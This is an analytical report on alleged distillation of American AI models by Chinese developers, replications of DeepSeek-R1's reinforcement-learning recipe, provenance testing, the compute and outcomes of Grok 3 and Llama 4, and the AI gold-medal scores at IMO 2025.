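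China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment on Anthropic's September claims, according to Exame (2026).

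DeepSeek had given its most specific answer a year earlier, on 17 September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, in Nature. The journal published the referees' questions and the answers alongside it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated. They acknowledged that its base model, V3, had trained on web pages and would have taken in any AI-written text they contained.

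This denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so it would still be true if DeepSeek had used those models to grade answers or to write ordinary conversation. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the referees had to judge the statement on its plausibility. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure.

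American companies have faced such claims too. In March 2023, The Information reported that Google had used ChatGPT conversations to train Bard, its chatbot at the time, which Google denied. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If several American developers also trained on rivals' outputs, distillation would help explain why they too reached similar capabilities at about the same time, but none of them has published exchange counts like Anthropic's.

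### How much of this concerns R1

Most of the documented exchanges took place more than a year after R1's release. A campaign in July 2026 cannot have contributed to a model from January 2025, though it makes it more believable that the same company was willing to do the same earlier. The table compares Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 with the earliest date the agencies give for distillation by each developer.

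| Model | Release | Earliest dated distillation by its developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Late 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Late 2024 |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | January 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | Mid-2025 |

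Going by these dates, the alleged copying could explain three of the seven models. The Chinese models that matched GPT-4 came out too early, as did Moonshot's first rival to o1. But the agencies date the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns from "at least" the times shown, so the campaigns may have started earlier. American companies may also have kept poorer records in 2024 or not looked for distillation then. The missing evidence in the table therefore does not show that no copying took place.

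The agencies claim directly that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3, but at least nine of the 12 teacher models they list came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared a month after R1, Grok 4 in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared at the end of September, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 in which the agencies say the distillation took place. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year. If so, most of the list has no bearing on whether the original R1 was a copy.

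The remaining teachers are GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". None of them would have helped much in teaching competition mathematics. GPT-4o solved about 9% of the AIME problems, while R1 solved about 80% and R1-Zero solved 15.6% before its reinforcement learning began. These models could have improved DeepSeek's general conversation or ordinary programming, but R1's skill at competition mathematics, its most striking ability, must have had another source.

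OpenAI's o1 would have been a much better teacher, but it is not on the list. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so a rival could have collected only its final answers and summaries. Final answers are useful for checking a student model's work, but competition problems usually come with answers.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. Buying that data would have been cheap. Ten billion tokens at GPT-4o's later price of $10 per million would have cost $100,000, or about 2% of the reported cost. The real objection is that a follower does not pay what the leader spent on developing the teacher model, but neither does anyone who learns from a published paper.

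Ten billion tokens would also be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation on the scale the agencies describe could have shaped post-training, but it could hardly have replaced pretraining.

### Repeating the recipe without a teacher

Other researchers could test whether DeepSeek's method needs an undisclosed teacher model by applying it to open models. If reinforcement learning alone produced strong reasoning in those models, DeepSeek did not need to copy.

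Within a week of R1's release, Weihao Zeng and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported such a test. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics, and trained it on 8,000 problems with known answers. A program checked the model's final answers, and they used no example solutions or reward model. The trained model solved ten of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (33.3%) and 77.2% of a sample from MATH, an easier set. It outscored Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model. Like R1-Zero, it began to write longer answers and check its own work.

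Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did something similar with a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check them and try again, at a cost of about $30 in rented chips. Their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned only to guess.

In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran a larger replication, applying a modified version of DeepSeek's algorithm to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The trained model scored about 50% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same starting model with its own version of the algorithm. The similar scores suggest that DeepSeek's description of its method was accurate and nearly complete.

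Open-R1 is weaker evidence on whether R1 could have been trained without another model's outputs, although people often cite it as a replication of R1. Hugging Face started the project in January 2025 to rebuild everything that DeepSeek had not released, including the training data and code. One of its first releases was a dataset of about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1. The project's first models learned from those solutions, so they show only how well R1's answers work as training data.

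Tunstall, who worked on Open-R1, judged DeepSeek's denial by all the attempts of outside laboratories. He told the magazine that the evidence was "fairly clear that you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". "Very high" overstates the performance of small models, since 33% on AIME is below o1-preview's score. The same recipe gave about 50% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 78% with V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

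That dependence is also the main weakness of these tests, because the starting models had already learned a good deal. Alibaba had used an earlier Qwen model to write part of the text on which it pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. The Hong Kong model had therefore learned indirectly from another model's output, although that model was also Alibaba's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), from Sea AI Lab in Singapore, found that Qwen2.5 base models sometimes paused and rechecked their work before any reinforcement learning.

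*Spurious Rewards* (2025), a University of Washington paper, showed the problem more clearly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model the Hong Kong team had used, but gave the rewards at random. Its score on MATH problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The same method mostly failed on models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI.

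The replications show that a capable base model can become a reasoning model without a teacher model's worked solutions. They do not settle whether R1 is a copy, because they do not show where its base model, V3, got its skill, and V3's training data included some answers from OpenAI's models that had been posted on the web. For the reasoning stage, though, DeepSeek's denial is credible. DeepSeek described a method that works, its explanation for the result does not depend on hidden data, and no accuser has produced evidence from before January 2025 that contradicts it.

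### What a teacher adds

DeepSeek also measured how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, each on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, most of them questions with complete reasoning and an answer. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the smaller models.

According to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark in DeepSeek's tests. The 70-billion-parameter student, which started from Meta's Llama, beat o1-mini on every benchmark except competitive programming.

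Two of the student models started from the same models as the replications that used no teacher, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The scores are for AIME 2024.

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning alone | Training on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% | 72.6% |

The teacher added 22 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger. The smaller model's comparison is not quite fair, because the Hong Kong team used 8,000 problems and DeepSeek used 800,000 examples. For the larger model, DeepSeek trained both versions itself and ran reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as for R1-Zero.

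It makes sense that a small model gains more from copying a large one than from reinforcement learning. A small model fails many problems at every attempt and learns nothing from those through reinforcement learning, but it can learn from worked solutions even to problems it would never have solved by itself. A large model that already solves a fair share of the problems can improve through reinforcement learning.

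The Hindustan Times cites a study from July 2026 with a similar result. A small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. According to the article, a developer would need far more data to match a frontier model.

These experiments show what a weak model can gain by distillation from a much stronger one. R1 was not in that position in January 2025, because no model whose reasoning users could read was clearly better. By 2026, the leading American models were further ahead in programming and agent tasks, so Chinese developers had more to gain from distilling them.

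### What 150,000 exchanges could do

Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was 150,000 exchanges. Even if every exchange had produced a usable worked solution, the total would be only 19% of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models, including an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model that became a good reasoning model.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges not to collect worked solutions but to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and rewrite politically sensitive replies so that they would pass censorship. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the team built its helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times, at least 264,000 judgments in all. Claude could not have done even that one grading job in 150,000 exchanges.

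But a small set of good examples can improve a model substantially. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford University published *s1*, which describes training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. Qwen's AIME score rose from 27% to 57%. The team had picked the questions carefully, and Qwen had already been trained on plenty of mathematics. Anthropic says that distillation also produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, though it did not publish the experiments.

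The count of 150,000 exchanges is therefore not enough to determine whether they mattered. They would have been too few to account for a model like R1 but easily enough to improve a model in a particular skill. Anthropic gave no dates for them, so they may well have come after R1. The 12.1 million exchanges of July 2026, however, were 15 times the size of the set used to train the distilled models. Even if only a tenth were useful, DeepSeek would have had more than a million examples.

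### Tracing a model's origin from its answers

Companies keep their account records private, but anyone can examine a model's output. Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, people noticed that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, and the Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models still sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could learn this from text on the web as easily as from a rival's service.

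Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran a more systematic test in early 2025. It trained three classifiers to recognize the writing styles of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and accepted an attribution only when all three agreed. On new texts from those four families, the wrong attribution rate was 0.04%. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI.

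The low error rate does not apply to R1, because Copyleaks measured it on model families that the classifiers had already seen, and R1 belongs to none of them. The classifiers could only choose one of the four known families or give no verdict, so they would often attribute a new model to OpenAI if its style was closest to OpenAI's, whether or not it had copied anything. To measure how often this kind of error occurs, Copyleaks would have needed to test many models that had certainly not trained on OpenAI's answers, and few of those exist now that such answers are common on the web.

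The same test also seems to have missed a known teacher model. Copyleaks reported that the classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts by Microsoft's Phi-4 and took this as a sign of independent training. But Microsoft had openly used an OpenAI model as Phi-4's teacher and generated much of its training text artificially. If the test can miss this link, a match or mismatch in style is poor evidence about any other model.

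In *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), another research group, led from China, measured how often models misidentified themselves under pressure and how closely their answers resembled GPT-4o's. The group reported high degrees of distillation for most well-known models, including DeepSeek-V3, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. The measure's error rate is unknown because the group had no list of models with known teachers to check it against.

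In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether one model's weights derive from another's. Their test checks whether two models, given many prompts, choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of its positive results were correct, and it caught 80–90% of the derived models. The test could detect a developer that had taken a rival's weights and trained them further, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. They did not design it to catch a model that started from its own weights and was trained only on another model's answers.

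The share of flagged models that are actually derived also depends on how common derived models are in the sample. Suppose that a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 6% of the others. If 50 of 100 models are derived, it flags about 43 correctly and three wrongly, so 93% of the models it flags are derived. If only five are derived, it flags about four correctly and six wrongly, so most of the models it flags are not derived. A court or government using such a test would have to decide beforehand how common copying is, which is what it wanted to find out.

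The developer of a teacher model can get much stronger evidence of copying by marking the model's answers in advance. Researchers at Meta showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices carries over to students that train on its text. They could detect the pattern with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the student's training text was marked. OpenAI has not said that its answers carried such a mark in 2024, so the method does not settle the argument about R1.

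### How much wider the gap would be without distillation

Published estimates of distillation's overall effect are scarce. EconoTimes notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The agencies claim that it makes development "significantly shorter" and cheaper, but the time saved could be weeks or years.

According to the Hindustan Times, researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. By that estimate, distillation would be saving Chinese developers a little under three to six months. The article does not explain how Khan arrived at his estimate.

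The compute figures for 2025 allow a rough check of Khan's estimate. The difference in compute between the largest Chinese and American training runs implied a lag about eight months longer than the actual one. If Khan is right, distillation could account for between a third and three-quarters of those eight months. His estimate is about 2026, so the comparison mixes years, but it suggests that his figure is not absurdly large. Better methods could also account for a good part of the eight months.

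Distillation probably saved less computing in early 2025 than it did later. It mainly lets a follower skip the leader's expensive reinforcement learning, and the Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. R1's own reinforcement learning was cheap. DeepSeek reported in Nature that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of V3. At the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek had assumed for V3, that is about 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on V3's 2,048 chips. With so little computing time involved, copying could not have saved much of it, although it might have spared DeepSeek some failed experiments.

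ByteDance is a rough comparison case. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost. He argued that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap with the leader but rarely overtake it. He also admitted that giving it up was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This supports the direction of Khan's estimate, but Zhang gave no number, and ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons too.

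A company that relies on distillation for its general ability must wait for the leader's model to come out before it can collect its outputs, and then it still has to train. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that the wait can be very short. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it. The comparison fits this limit on general ability, but it is too strict for particular tests, where a student model can beat its teacher, as Microsoft claimed for Phi-4 in science and mathematics.

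Anthropic's new protections may eventually provide a real test. In October 2026, the company reported early results in which distillers collected 90–99% less data than before. If distillation was saving Chinese developers several months, their lag should grow during 2027. However, the distillers still have the data they collected earlier and can turn to other companies' models. A longer lag could also come from the tighter American rules on renting chips.

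## xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4: what large computing budgets bought

Copying and clever engineering are most useful to developers that are short of chips. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of them in early 2025, when they released new models within seven weeks of each other. xAI was less than two years old, and its Grok 3 came close to the leaders. Meta had more money and a longer record, but its Llama 4 models did poorly in independent tests. If money and chips were enough to keep up, Meta should have done at least as well as xAI.

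### Grok 3 and the Colossus cluster

xAI brought its Tennessee data center, Colossus, online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it held 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about six times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Musk wrote that the work took 122 days from start to finish. By the time it launched Grok 3, xAI had a 200,000-chip cluster on which it planned to train still larger models, according to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025).

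At Grok 3's launch on 17 February 2025, xAI's researchers claimed to have used 10 to 15 times as much compute for it as for Grok-2 (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the claim implies 3.0 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Epoch's own estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times its figure for GPT-4. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶.

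These estimates rely heavily on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The total of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is at least physically possible, since 100,000 H100s running at the speed Meta got from its own would reach it in 133 days, or from early September to mid-January.

The table shows scores that xAI published for Grok 3 without reasoning and for three rivals.

| Test | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
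|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.2% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| GPQA | 75.4% | 59.1% | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 72.6% |

xAI also showed a reasoning version, which was still in training, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). It reached 93.3% on AIME 2025, a competition held only a week earlier, so it can hardly have memorized the problems. But xAI got that score by having the model answer each problem 64 times and using the consensus answer, so a user who asked once should expect worse.

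Independent scores were good but less impressive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Grok 3 an index score of 138.7, behind o1 at 142.3 and about level with R1 at 139.3. The smaller Grok-3 mini scored higher, at 140.7, so Epoch probably tested Grok 3 without reasoning. Grok 3 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (137.2), a model without reasoning released ten days later, but Epoch's 90% interval for Grok 3 is six points wide, so the order of the two is uncertain.

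*Go Grok Yourself*, a roundup of responses to the Grok 3 launch, includes one reaction that there is ["no obvious secret sauce"] to building a frontier model if a company has talent and chips.

*Go Grok Yourself* replied that xAI's success had not been obvious in advance and was a reason to think better of the company's competence. Llama 4 supports this caution, because Meta had talent and chips and still fell short.

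### Llama 4 and the model Meta did not release

In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B put Meta at most 71 days behind the frontier. That October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s. The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) cites a report that Meta then postponed the launch several times because the models missed its own benchmark targets.

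On 5 April 2025, Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17 billion parameters for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) called Scout the best model in its class for handling both text and images, and *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that Maverick beat GPT-4o in Meta's own tests.

Maverick did less well in outside tests by the evaluation company Vals AI (2025), where its average accuracy was 67.0%, against 69.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.7% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. It came fifth of 27 models on GPQA, whose questions are public, but 28th of 34 on a private test of tax questions. Meta may have tuned its models to public tests, as it did with the variants it tried on Arena, or Maverick may just have been weak on tax questions.

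Some of the early criticism of Llama 4 was unfair. Artificial Analysis had been marking correct answers wrong when the models wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. Once it accepted them, Scout's score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though both still trailed DeepSeek.

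Meta used surprisingly little compute to train Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Its model card lists about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The card also lists 7.4 million H100-hours for both models together, or about three days on 100,000 chips.

The large model was Behemoth, whose outputs Meta used to help train Maverick. Epoch AI estimated Behemoth's compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while it was still in training. Meta planned to launch it in April, then June, then autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Nusca (2025) wrote in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially and that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

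The table compares the three models. Its lags use the shorter and longer counts from the earlier comparison of release dates, but with a slightly older edition of Epoch's scores.

| | Grok 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 17 February 2025 | 5 April 2025 | Previewed, not released |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| ECI (90% interval) | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) | 132.7 (122.8–134.7) | – |
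| Lag in days | 62–158 | 205–316 | – |

Epoch dates Grok 3 to 9 April, when programmers gained access to it, which would make its lag 113–209 days. Maverick was further behind whichever date is used for Grok 3.

Grok 3 used about 200 times as much compute as Maverick and nine times as much as Behemoth, so the two companies got different results from very different amounts of compute. Meta owned enough chips for a run like xAI's but had not completed one. It also needed chips for its social networks and advertising, and it has not published how much it spent on experiments or abandoned runs.

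Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came from the laboratory it had set up after Llama 4 and staffed partly with recruits from rivals. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 April 2026 that Meta had released the model after rebuilding its training methods over nine months. Artificial Analysis judged that Muse Spark closed Meta's gap to the frontier in a single release, though it was weaker on agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

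Meta claims that its new pretraining methods match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It based the claim on a scaling law fitted to small models, an approach similar to the one it used to plan Llama 3. By the estimate used earlier for GPT-4's rivals, algorithms were becoming about 2.8 times more efficient each year, so a year of ordinary progress would explain only part of a tenfold gain. If the claim is right, Maverick's methods were probably three or four times less efficient than they should have been. Nobody outside Meta has checked the figure, and the company had an interest in making the rebuild look successful.

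### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of developers' secret methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. They used the standard formula to calculate each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, and measured its ability by its MMLU-Pro score, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero.

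Their regression equation is:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Yᵢ is the log-odds of model i's score, or ln(score / (1 − score)), and cᵢ is its compute. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and β is how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to Yᵢ. The term δₜ is the advantage of models released in a later period, which captures methods that spread across the industry. The term νⱼ is the lasting advantage of developer j, and εᵢ is the remainder, which is specific to model i.

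The estimated β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% (log-odds of zero) would score about 69% (log-odds of 0.79) with ten times the compute.

Dividing any other effect by β (0.79) gives the equivalent change in compute, as a power of ten. Models from the last period, mid-2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first period with the same compute. Matching their scores in early 2023 would therefore have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5).

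The developer effects are measured the same way, relative to small developers. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. The published coefficients imply ratios of about 4.8 for Meta and 13 for xAI, but the xAI estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 1.5 to almost 120 within one standard error.

Differences among one developer's models were about as large as differences between developers. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient at turning compute into scores than those at the 10th.

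Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last. The adjusted score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while GPT-4.5's model effect subtracted 1.3. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

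### Problems with the compute figures

The conclusion about the frontier depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used a figure of 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), taken from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times less, though it rates that figure as low-precision.

With Epoch's figure and the same β, extra compute would contribute about 1.5 to the log-odds, roughly 60% of the improvement, instead of 2.9. The large negative effect for GPT-4.5 would also disappear. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people in February 2025 saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment and a sign that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile, which makes it an awkward model to use as evidence for the value of compute.

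Mertens and colleagues expected doubts about the website's estimates, so they repeated the analysis without those estimates. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model, with compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches a calculation that uses all of V3's parameters instead of only those active for each token. V3's real compute was about one-eighteenth of that.

With the corrected figure, compute would explain only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to V3. This estimate is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β. The error probably makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was, so the factor of 2.3 is likely too low.

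Some of the efficiency implied by Microsoft's factor of 60.5 may come from distillation, because Microsoft used an OpenAI model as the teacher for Phi-4. The equation includes Microsoft's compute but not OpenAI's, and Mertens and colleagues count a good teacher model as part of a developer's secret sauce.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because 770 of the entries are variants of 211 base models and share their compute figures. Most of the analysis uses one benchmark, although a repeat with difficult mathematics problems gave similar results. In that repeat, shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, and the spread between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

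Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Much of the progress in 2025 came from reinforcement learning, so the results apply better to the race to match GPT-4 than to the one that followed o1.

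### Whether compute explains both cases

Grok 3 fits the general finding that a newcomer with enough chips can get close to the frontier, but its score was lower than its compute would predict. It used about 140 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. If the two developers were equally efficient, the regression predicts that this increase would raise V3's adjusted MMLU-Pro score from 73% to about 94%. xAI's reported score is equivalent to 78%. Mertens and colleagues found a smaller β of 0.47 for the larger models of major developers, but even that predicts 88%.

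Grok 3 did better on other tests, leading V3 by 16 points on GPQA. On Epoch's index it was five or six points ahead of the original V3, or about five months of progress. xAI's spending seems to have bought speed more than a large lead. The company took 19 months from its founding to come within a few months of OpenAI, which had been training language models for years.

Llama 4 came out days after the study's data end, so it can be used to test the equation. Maverick used far less compute than Grok 3 and scored lower, as the equation predicts. But it scored five points higher than Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch's index with about one-seventeenth as much compute. By its own training run, Maverick was quite efficient, but this comparison overstates its efficiency because the compute figure leaves out Behemoth, which helped to train it.

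The equation cannot explain why Meta got so little from its chips, because it uses the compute of finished models, not the compute a company owns or spends on failures. Meta's developer factor of 4.8 did not predict this either, since it is an average over the company's earlier models. The 41-fold spread within developers suggests that it is not unusual for a good developer to produce a poor model. But that spread is the variation the regression leaves unexplained, so it does not identify a cause.

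### Counting only the successes

The study's choice of developers also favours successful ones. Mertens and colleagues estimated separate effects for ten developers. Seven qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one with an adjusted score above 30%. The researchers added OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic because these had released well-known, high-performing models. This selection is sensible for measuring how good developers differ, but it cannot show how often a developer with a large budget fails.

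Suppose ten companies each spend the same large amount of compute training a model. Four reach the frontier and publish their scores, and six give up without releasing one. A researcher who sees only those four would conclude that this much compute always produces a frontier model, although only 40% of the attempts succeeded. Behemoth would be one of the unreleased models, and outsiders know about it only because Meta previewed it and journalists reported its delays.

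Models trained with more compute sometimes score lower. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, trained Falcon-180B with more than four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Falcon came out two months after Llama 2 70B and scored 111.3 on Epoch AI's index, against Llama's 113.6. Nine months after Falcon, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.3 with slightly less compute than Falcon.

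Meta is a more telling case because it had nearly everything that might explain the others' success, yet it fell behind in April 2025. It had the chips, it could read DeepSeek's reports, and it knew from o1 and R1 what was possible. Researchers who studied Meta in July 2024 or April 2026 would have listed it among the developers that kept up, and they could easily have credited those same chips and papers.

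## Two gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both models solved problems one to five and failed on problem six. Google had no access to OpenAI's model, and two days is far too short to train a new model. The two results are therefore a good test of whether rivals can reach the same capability at about the same time without copying each other.

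### Marks and graders

The contest has six problems, each worth up to seven points. Contestants write complete proofs for three problems on each of two days, with 4.5 hours a day. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points, a silver 28 and a bronze 19, and 72 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*.

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes the marking from the inside. The name is a pseudonym of Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach who helped mark problem three. Before the exam, the graders, called coordinators, agree how many points each kind of partial progress should earn. The coordinators and each country's team leader then read the scripts separately and meet to settle the marks. The leader makes the best honest case for the pupil, and the coordinators keep the standard equal across countries.

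Google gave its model's proofs to these coordinators, who confirmed that all five were complete and correct. Google's own account, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), adds that this review did not cover the model or how Google had run it. OpenAI did not enter the contest, according to *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025). Three former IMO medallists independently graded each of its proofs, according to OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

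The difference in graders matters little because both companies published their proofs for anyone to check, but outsiders cannot verify how much help the models had. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a grader asked whether the companies had published their exact prompts, since a few added words can make a problem much easier. The grader would count it as cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for problem four. Google has said its instructions included general hints and tips on IMO problems.

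### What each company said about its method

In 2024 Google's specialized systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold-medal cutoff. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then ran for two to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit.

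Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on more data about proofs and multi-step problems. Google also gave the model access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

OpenAI's team put more emphasis on generality. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers say they preferred general-purpose techniques to tools built for mathematics, and they credit reinforcement learning and much more computing while the model answers. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes one side's remark that the other's approach was "a bit different than ours", but no details of the difference.

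Both teams had to find a way to reward proofs, which lack the known final answers that R1's mathematics training relied on. OpenAI's team described its work as reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Neither company has published how it rewarded proofs, so outsiders can tell that the two approaches were broadly similar but not whether they solved this problem in the same way.

### Why the date and the score coincided

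The announcements were two days apart because the IMO takes place once a year. A company that reached this level in April and one that reached it in July would both announce the result in July.

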